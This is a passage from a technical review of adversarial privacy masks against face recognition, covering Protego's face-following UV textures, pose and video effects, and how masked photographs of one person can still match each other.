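One simple way to flatten a face is to wrap a cylinder around the head and unroll it. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, use the formulas

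v = α₁ arctan(x/z) + β₁ and u = α₂ y + β₂.

Here x, y and z are a point's sideways, upward and forward positions on a model of the head, and the α and β values scale and shift the result to fit the map. The model's axes turn with the head, so the tip of the nose has x = 0, and therefore v = β₁, whichever way the person is looking.

Lyu and colleagues use the map to add adversarial make-up, but they generate new make-up for every photograph. Protego keeps a reusable pattern there, which Wang and colleagues call a privacy protection texture. It applies the texture as follows:

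1. Find the face in the photograph.
2. Estimate which point of the UV map each pixel of the face shows.
3. Read the texture at each of these points. This operation, called grid sampling, produces a mask of the same size as the face image.
4. Subtract the mask from the image and clip any values outside the valid range.

*SMIRK* (Retsinas, Filntisis and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that Protego uses for the second step. From a single photograph, the network estimates the settings of a standard head model with 5,023 points. These settings cover the shape of the face, the expression (including the jaw and eyelids) and the direction of the head.

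The tip of the nose illustrates how a mask that follows the face differs from a fixed pattern. By the rough face measurements used earlier, turning the head 30 degrees moves the tip about seven pixels sideways relative to the midpoint between the eyes. Suppose it is in column 56 of a frontal crop and column 63 of the turned one. The pattern values and UV position in this table are also invented.

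| | Frontal photograph | Head turned by 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Column that shows the nose tip | 56 | 63 |
| Effect of a fixed pattern there | lowers the pixel value by 12 | raises it by 12 |
| UV position of the nose tip | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.40) |
| Effect of the bent texture there | lowers the pixel value by 12 | lowers it by 12 |

The fitting procedure chose the fixed pattern's value at this pixel for the side of the nose, which column 63 showed in the frontal photographs. If a brighter nose tip makes this person easier to recognise, the fixed pattern now raises the similarity at this pixel, while the texture still lowers it.

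Chow and colleagues only resize their mask to the face crop, so it behaves like the fixed pattern in the table. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an intermediate method that finds 68 landmarks in each photograph and shifts, rotates, stretches and slants a shared pattern to match them as closely as possible. Because the nose sticks out from the face, no such transformation can match the nose, eyes, mouth and jaw all at once when the head turns.

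A pattern worn on the face moves with it, without any software. The survey by Wei and colleagues covers adversarial patterns on fabric masks, as well as AT3D, a textured mesh that people can 3D-print and wear. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that AT3D requires specialised printing and a precise fit. AT3D also can't protect photographs that already exist.

### Fitting the texture

Grid sampling is differentiable, so the fitting procedure can calculate how each texture value affects the similarity score. A pixel usually falls between stored texture values and takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. If one value has a weight of 75% and the next has 25%, the pixel's gradient is passed back to them in the same proportions. The nose tip appears in column 56 of one photograph and column 63 of another, and its texture value collects gradients from both.

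In the earlier notation, let T be the texture and S(x) the table of weights used to sample it for photograph x. The masked photograph is x − S(x)T, and to first order

s(x − S(x)T) ≈ s(x) − (S(x)ᵀv(x))·T.

A fixed pattern works on a new photograph to the extent that the pixel gradients v(x) agree across photographs. For a texture, the gradients only have to agree after S(x)ᵀ has moved them onto the flattened face. This removes disagreement caused by the nose being in a different pixel column. It doesn't help if darkening the nose lowers the score in one photograph and raises it in another.

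Wang and colleagues fit the texture on four photographs at a time, and each step changes every texture value by a tenth of the limit. A value needs 10 steps to go from zero to the limit, compared with 8 in OPOM and 63 in Chameleon. The objective is to lower the similarity between masked and unmasked photographs, and between masked photographs of the same person. A penalty applies when the masked photographs' average structural similarity to the originals falls below 0.95.

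### The evidence on pose

Wang and colleagues tested their mask with and without the 3D design. They measured recall, which for a person with K photographs in the database is the share of the top K results that show that person, so a lower recall means a more effective mask. Average recall was 18.09% with the 3D design and 20.51% without it. At these rates, a search for someone with 92 photographs in the database, the number Bradley Cooper has, would return about 17 of them in the top 92 results with the 3D design and about 19 without it.

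These averages could hide a large benefit for extreme poses and expressions, where Wang and colleagues say the design helps most. If one search in ten used an extreme pose and the whole gain came from those searches, recall on them would have fallen by 24 points. A gain of about two points on every kind of photograph would fit the averages equally well.

The comparison also measures more than the effect of pose. Both the query and the database photographs are masked, and protection in this test depends mostly on the part of the objective that pushes masked photographs apart. Bending the texture gives every photograph a different pixel pattern, which alone might keep masked photographs slightly further apart, even if the texture hid unfamiliar poses no better than a fixed pattern.

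The fitting conditions were generous, with 67 to 81 photographs for each of the four celebrities whose numbers the paper lists and a perturbation limit of about 16, twice OPOM's. So many photographs probably include a range of poses, which would also help a fixed pattern and could have narrowed the gap between it and the texture. The texture might have a bigger advantage for someone with only ten photographs, though nobody appears to have tested this, because gradients from the nose in a frontal photograph also help to protect the nose in a turned one.

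Protego changes only the face, whereas Chameleon's mask covers the whole crop. If the version without the 3D design also covered the whole crop, Protego protected slightly better while changing a smaller area, which counts in the design's favour.

Avatars allow a more direct test of pose. In *AEGIS*, Wolkiewicz, Pechko and colleagues (2025) hid the identity of animated head models, made up of many small coloured blobs, by slightly changing the blobs' colours. The pattern is part of the head, so it follows every turn exactly and there is no UV map to estimate. They fitted it to random views rotated by up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) sideways and up or down, then tested the avatars of 60 people on recognition models they hadn't used in the fitting.

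| Version | Matched from the front, % | Matching views on a grid of 81, % | People matched from at least one view, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limit of 0.2 everywhere | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Limit of 0.2, higher at the eyes and nose and lower elsewhere | 1.25 | 10 | 36 |
| Equal limit of 0.3 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These limits apply to the avatar's colour settings and aren't comparable with pixel limits. Part of the increase from the second column to the third is expected, because 81 views give a recognition system 81 chances. For each person, the frontal test also uses a different reference from the grid test, so the two can be compared only roughly.

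Even so, the middle row shows that a frontal test can be misleading. Wolkiewicz and colleagues attribute its high leakage to traces of identity that emerge at oblique angles when the changes are concentrated on a few regions. A pattern can therefore be correctly placed on the face and still fail when the head turns. The stronger mask in the last row nearly solves the problem, but it lowers structural similarity from 0.88 to 0.81.

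### Speed and video

Protego takes 93 milliseconds to protect a photograph on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card. This is about 18 times faster than the fastest image-specific method that Zhong and Deng timed, although they used different hardware. Adding a fixed pattern takes almost no time. Processed one frame after another, a minute of video at 25 frames a second would take Protego about 2 minutes 20 seconds, which would be too slow for a live call.

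The visual benefit is also clearest in video. When a head turns under a fixed pattern, the pattern keeps facing forward and can look like a faint second face, which Wang and colleagues call a phantom face. In their demonstration videos, Protego's pattern moves with the features and looks more natural than Chameleon's or OPOM's. On photographs, Protego's structural similarity is about the same as Chameleon's and much higher than OPOM's. For video, Wang and colleagues provide example clips and frames but no viewer ratings, and they don't count the frames in which a recognition system still identifies the person.

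*KVeil* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a face-following pattern against video generators that imitate people. It computes the pattern for one frame, finds 68 facial landmarks in every frame, and stretches the pattern to line the landmarks up. A second pattern covers the background and stays the same throughout the clip. After 1,500 steps of training on protected clips, a generator produced videos that resembled the person clearly less when the clips included the face pattern. The comparison clips had no face pattern at all, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from following the face.

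Bending may also have a disadvantage in video. For an earlier phase of the same competition, Li and colleagues used one fixed pattern for all 113 frames of a clip, because averaging neighbouring frames can weaken patterns computed separately for each frame. Averaging leaves a fixed pattern unchanged. It should also preserve a bent pattern while the head is still, but will blur it along with the face when the head moves.

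*Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) also avoids bending its patterns. It computes a short sequence of them for each person and repeats that sequence through all of the person's videos. Both works are about video generators, so they don't show which design hides people better from a face search engine.

### What the flattened map leaves out

The UV map records where each part of the face is, but not how it is lit. If a lamp moves from left to right, the texture stays in the correct place, but the gradients beneath it can change sign. SMIRK can't help correct for this because Retsinas and colleagues designed it to work without needing to estimate lighting.

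Occlusion causes two problems. First, the map describes the surface of a head model, not objects in front of it, so if someone wears sunglasses, Protego subtracts from the lenses the part of the texture meant for the eyes. Second, Retsinas and colleagues report that SMIRK is sensitive to occlusion because its training data didn't include any, and that it estimates a more intense expression when parts of the face are missing. If a hand covers the mouth, for instance, SMIRK might estimate a wide-open mouth, which would put the texture for the chin too low.

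The map also contains errors when nothing covers the face. Retsinas and colleagues compared SMIRK's estimates from frontal-camera pictures with 3D scans of five people making 6,324 facial expressions in total. The estimated surface was 1.28 mm from the scan on average, and the maximum error was 5.98 mm, or about 0.7 and 3.5 pixels at the scale of the nose example. The average error is only about a tenth of the distance by which a fixed pattern misses the nose tip.

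This estimate is probably optimistic for turned heads, which the test didn't include. Measuring the distance to a surface also misses errors in which a point slides along it, for example from the middle of the cheek towards the ear. Protego is partly protected against such errors because it uses SMIRK's imperfect maps during fitting too. A pattern that works only when the map is exact would do badly there, so fitting should favour patterns that tolerate small misplacements.

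Turning the head also squeezes parts of the texture in the image. If a patch of cheek faces 45 degrees away from the camera in a frontal photograph, and the head turns until the patch faces 75 degrees away, it shrinks to 37% of its former width. A strip of texture that filled ten pixel columns now has to fit into about four, and grid sampling may skip some of its values. The same texture map therefore produces a different pixel pattern.

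Finally, fitting can only optimize the texture for parts of the face that the photographs show. *UV-GAN* (2017) notes that a UV map taken from a single photograph is always incomplete because the face hides part of itself. Texture values for hidden parts receive no gradient, so they keep their initial values. If all ten of a user's photographs are frontal, this may happen to much of the side of the face, which is most of what a profile shows. Wang and colleagues rely on photographs from diverse angles to fill the map, so the user still has to supply varied pictures.

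Two methods from earlier 3D work could fill the gaps. Lyu and colleagues repair hidden or shadowed parts of a make-up pattern by mirroring the other half of the face. This could help if all the photographs show the same side, but not if they are all frontal. *UV-GAN* trains a network to complete the map and then renders the face in new poses. Its purpose was to make recognition more accurate, but Protego could add these pictures to its fitting photographs, much as FaceCloak uses synthetic ones.

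## When two masked photographs of the same person match each other

A mask can keep someone's new photographs from matching old ones in a database and still leave the new photographs easy to match with one another. The same pattern is added to every photograph, so it may move every embedding in roughly the same direction. The masked embeddings would then be far from the unmasked ones but still close to one another.

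*Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (Newton, Sweeney and Malin, 2003) described this problem for cruder ways of hiding a face. With a black bar over the eyes, recognition software matched only 2% of altered photographs to their unaltered versions. When the researchers also put the bar on the stored photographs and retrained the software on such pictures, it matched 100%. That result was almost guaranteed, because both copies came from the same photograph and adding the bar to both made them identical. A fair test of an adversarial mask needs two different photographs of the person.

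### The effect of a shared shift

Suppose embeddings had three numbers, and two unmasked photographs of one person had embeddings (0.894, 0.447, 0) and (0.894, −0.447, 0). Both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.60. The mask adds 2 to each third number, and the recognition system rescales the results to length 1, which gives (0.40, 0.20, 0.894) and (0.40, −0.20, 0.894).

| Photographs compared | Similarity |
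|---|---|
| Both unmasked | 0.60 |
| One masked, the other unmasked | 0.27 |
| Both masked | 0.92 |

The masked photographs match each other better than the originals did, because the mask adds the same large component to both embeddings, and this outweighs the small component in which they differ. In general, if the originals have similarity s and the mask adds the same vector of length r to both unit-length embeddings, at right angles to each, the similarity is s/√(1 + r²) when one photograph is masked and 1 − (1 − s)/(1 + r²) when both are. A longer vector lowers the similarity in the first case and raises it in the second.

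A mask can move photographs in different directions and still keep them all from matching the originals. If it moved the second photograph by the same amount along a fourth dimension, each masked photograph would still have a similarity of 0.27 to the other's original, but the two masked photographs would have a similarity of only 0.12 to each other.

To first order, a mask Δ moves the embedding of photograph x by J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the embedding at x. For individual universality, the mask must move the embedding of every photograph away from the person's stored face, but the movements can differ in all other directions. The objectives described so far neither reward nor penalise such differences. Photographs of one person tend to have similar Jacobians, so the mask is likely to shift their embeddings in similar ways.

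### Several masks for one person

Recognition services keep collecting new pictures, including masked ones, so Zhong and Deng went beyond their main test and put masks on both the probe and the person's gallery photograph. They then computed sets of five and ten masks per person and put different masks on the two photographs. These are top-1 protection rates on Privacy-Commons, in percent, with a Softmax surrogate and an ArcFace target:

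| Masks per person | Only the probe masked | Both photographs masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 82.8 |
| 10 | 54.7 | 81.4 |

A single mask protects far less once the gallery photograph carries it too. This holds for every combination of surrogate and target that Zhong and Deng tried, with protection rates between 9.3% and 24.5% when both photographs are masked. Without any masks the rate would be close to zero, so the shared mask still helps a little. In the three-number example, the shared mask made matching easier than no mask at all, so OPOM's real shifts are probably less uniform than the shifts in that example.

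To compute a set of masks, Zhong and Deng push each masked photograph away from the person's region, as before, and also push versions of the photograph with different masks away from each other. Two differently masked photographs match less often than a masked photograph and an original because both masked photographs have moved, and in different directions.

Using more masks weakens protection against the originals, which falls from 78.0% with one mask to 54.7% with ten. A single mask can use the most effective direction, but a set must also include less effective ones within the same pixel limit. The masks in a large set also seem to vary in strength, since the spread Zhong and Deng report around the average grows from 1.9 points with five masks to 8.3 with ten.

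Whether five masks are better than one depends on how many of the person's gallery photographs are masked. If the user picks one of the five at random for each picture, a fifth of the masked pairs will share a mask. If those pairs get the same 20.1% protection as the single mask, the average for masked pairs is 0.8 × 82.8 + 0.2 × 20.1, or about 70%. Five masks then do better overall once about a fifth of the gallery photographs are masked.

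This calculation overstates how well the set of masks protects the user, because it considers one gallery photograph at a time. If a search engine holds 50 masked photographs of the user, about ten have the same mask as the probe, and a single match is enough to expose the user. Zhong and Deng call their experiment a preliminary exploration.

Switching between masks also helps only if they move the face in different directions, and masks that look different may not do so. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to imitate Instagram filters while hiding the face from recognition software. Each filter is meant for everyone rather than for one person, and its changes depend on the photograph. Without filters, an ArcFace model matched 90.5% of pairs of photographs of the same person. It matched 11.7% with one version of the Sutro filter on one photograph in each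 pair, and 97% with that version on both.

Lagogiannis and colleagues suggest that users could choose among many filters, because separately trained filters are unlikely to move a face to the same place, but their results only partly support this. They trained one version of each filter against two recognition models and tested six combinations of two different filters. The three combinations that included Sutro matched in 2% to 9% of pairs, but the other three matched in 88% to 93%. With versions trained against ArcFace alone, all six combinations matched in 84% to 89%. Training masks separately therefore doesn't ensure that they differ, and an objective that pushes them apart, such as Zhong and Deng's, is probably safer.

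Using the same filter on everyone's photographs could also make strangers match. In the example with three numbers, two strangers with a similarity of 0 would reach 0.80 if both received the same shift. Lagogiannis and colleagues tested only pairs that show the same person, so the 97% may partly reflect a filter that makes the model represent all faces similarly. A personal mask has less of this effect, because strangers' photographs have other masks or none.

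### Rewarding masked photographs for spreading out

Protego keeps one pattern per person and tries to make that pattern move different photographs in different directions. Wang and colleagues fit it by minimising, for a batch of masked photographs and averaged over the surrogate models,

−log det G + (average similarity of each masked photograph to its own original).

G is the Gram matrix, the table of similarities between all the masked photographs in the batch. The second term moves each masked photograph away from its original, and the first moves the masked photographs away from one another. For two photographs with similarity c, the table has 1 on the diagonal and c in the other two places, and its determinant is

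det G = 1 − c².

This is the square of the area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two embeddings. The parallelogram is flat, with zero area, when the embeddings point in the same direction, and is a square with an area of 1 when they are at right angles.

| Similarity c | det G | Penalty, −log det G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.92 |
| 0.92 | 0.15 | 1.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

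Reducing the similarity from 0.99 to 0.92 lowers the penalty by about 2, over four times as much as reducing it from 0.60 to 0. Fitting therefore lowers the penalty most by separating photographs whose embeddings nearly coincide. Protego uses batches of four, for which the determinant is the square of a four-dimensional volume. If any two of the four embeddings coincide, the volume is zero, however far away the other two are. The average similarity could be low despite such a pair.

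The pattern is the same each time, so any difference in how it moves the embeddings of two photographs has to come from the photographs. Wang and colleagues describe the aim as making the recognition model hypersensitive, so that a slight change of expression gives a masked face a very different embedding. This is compatible with the idea that a mask should sit at a flat optimum, where small changes to the photograph have little effect on the embedding's distance from the person's region. That distance can stay large while the masked embedding moves around outside the region.

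The spreading term accounts for most of Protego's effect when both sides carry masks. The figures are recall on FaceScrub, the share of the top results that show the right person, so lower is better:

| Masks | Recall, % |
|---|---|
| None | 71.68 |
| Protego on the queries or the database, but not both | at most 1.05 |
| Protego on both | 18.09 |
| Protego on both, without the spreading term | 78.52 |

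Without the spreading term, masks on both sides make the person easier to find than no masks, as in the example with three numbers. This version still bends its pattern to fit each face, so using a different pixel pattern for each photograph doesn't prevent clustering. On LFW, the full method lowers recall from 70.09% to 20.00% with masks on both sides.

Chameleon and OPOM do much worse than Protego when both photographs are masked. Wang and colleagues describe Protego's reduction in recall as 3.5 times better than Chameleon's and 2.7 times better than OPOM's. If this compares the reductions, recall was about 56% with Chameleon and 52% with OPOM. If it compares the remaining recall, it was about 63% and 49%. When someone blurs, compresses or resizes the masked photographs, recall ranges from 49% to 63% with Chameleon and from 33% to 45% with OPOM, but hardly changes with Protego. The comparison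 apparently used only one OPOM mask per person, so it doesn't show whether Protego beats a set of five OPOM masks.

Protego reduces the clustering but does not eliminate it, since its recall is still about 17 times higher with masks on both sides than on one. How much clustering remains also depends on the recognition model. With three surrogates, recall fell from 98% to 34% on one unfamiliar model, MagFace, and from 82% to 20% on another, FaceNet.

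These results are relevant to individual universality because Wang and colleagues hadn't used any of the query photographs to compute the mask. But they had used most of the database photographs, so the results don't show how well the mask prevents two new photographs from matching each other. A user needs that protection for pictures taken after the mask is computed.

### Which search each test represents

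| Query | Person's photographs in the database | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Unmasked | Someone searches with a newly posted picture, and the database holds only pictures from before the user began masking |
| Unmasked | Masked | Someone photographs the user in the street and looks for their online profiles |
| Masked | Masked | Someone downloads one of the user's posted pictures and looks for the others |

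Zhong and Deng mainly test the first case, and Chow and colleagues test the second. Both cases are relevant to someone who has just started using a mask, because nearly all their photographs in the database are still unmasked. Wang and colleagues are therefore too dismissive of such users' situation when they call these cases easy but unrealistic. The third case becomes more important as masked photographs accumulate. When Wang and colleagues increased the share of masked photographs in the database, recall for masked queries stayed low with Protego but rose with Chameleon and OPOM.

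The original statement of the problem covers only the first two cases. It asks for every masked photograph to be farther than t from the person's region, and a mask that sent them all to one distant point would satisfy it perfectly. FaceCloak comes close to aiming for this, since the loss in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* pulls all of a person's masked pictures towards the same distant face and has no term that spreads them out. Covering the third case requires a second condition,

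D( f(X_i + Δ), f(X_k + Δ) ) > t for every two different photographs X_i and X_k.

The two conditions can conflict. A method that makes the mask's effect more consistent across photographs should raise the protection rate in the standard test, but it may also make the masked photographs match each other more closely. Nobody appears to have checked whether methods such as gradient accumulation or synthetic pictures have this side effect.

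The third case matters even if no masked photograph ever matches an unmasked one. Lagogiannis and colleagues give the example of a user who has a professional profile and is also a political activist under a pseudonym. If the pictures on both accounts carry the same mask, a search starting from the professional profile could find the activist account and connect it to a name.

Someone could also make such connections without a query by grouping similar faces with clustering software. *Ulixes* (2020) tested this with 30 photographs of each of 30 people and varied the share of masked pictures. Its accuracy score can remain at 100% when one person's pictures split into two groups, such as one masked and one unmasked. That is a sensible way to score the risk, because a name attached to any masked picture would then identify the other pictures in its group.
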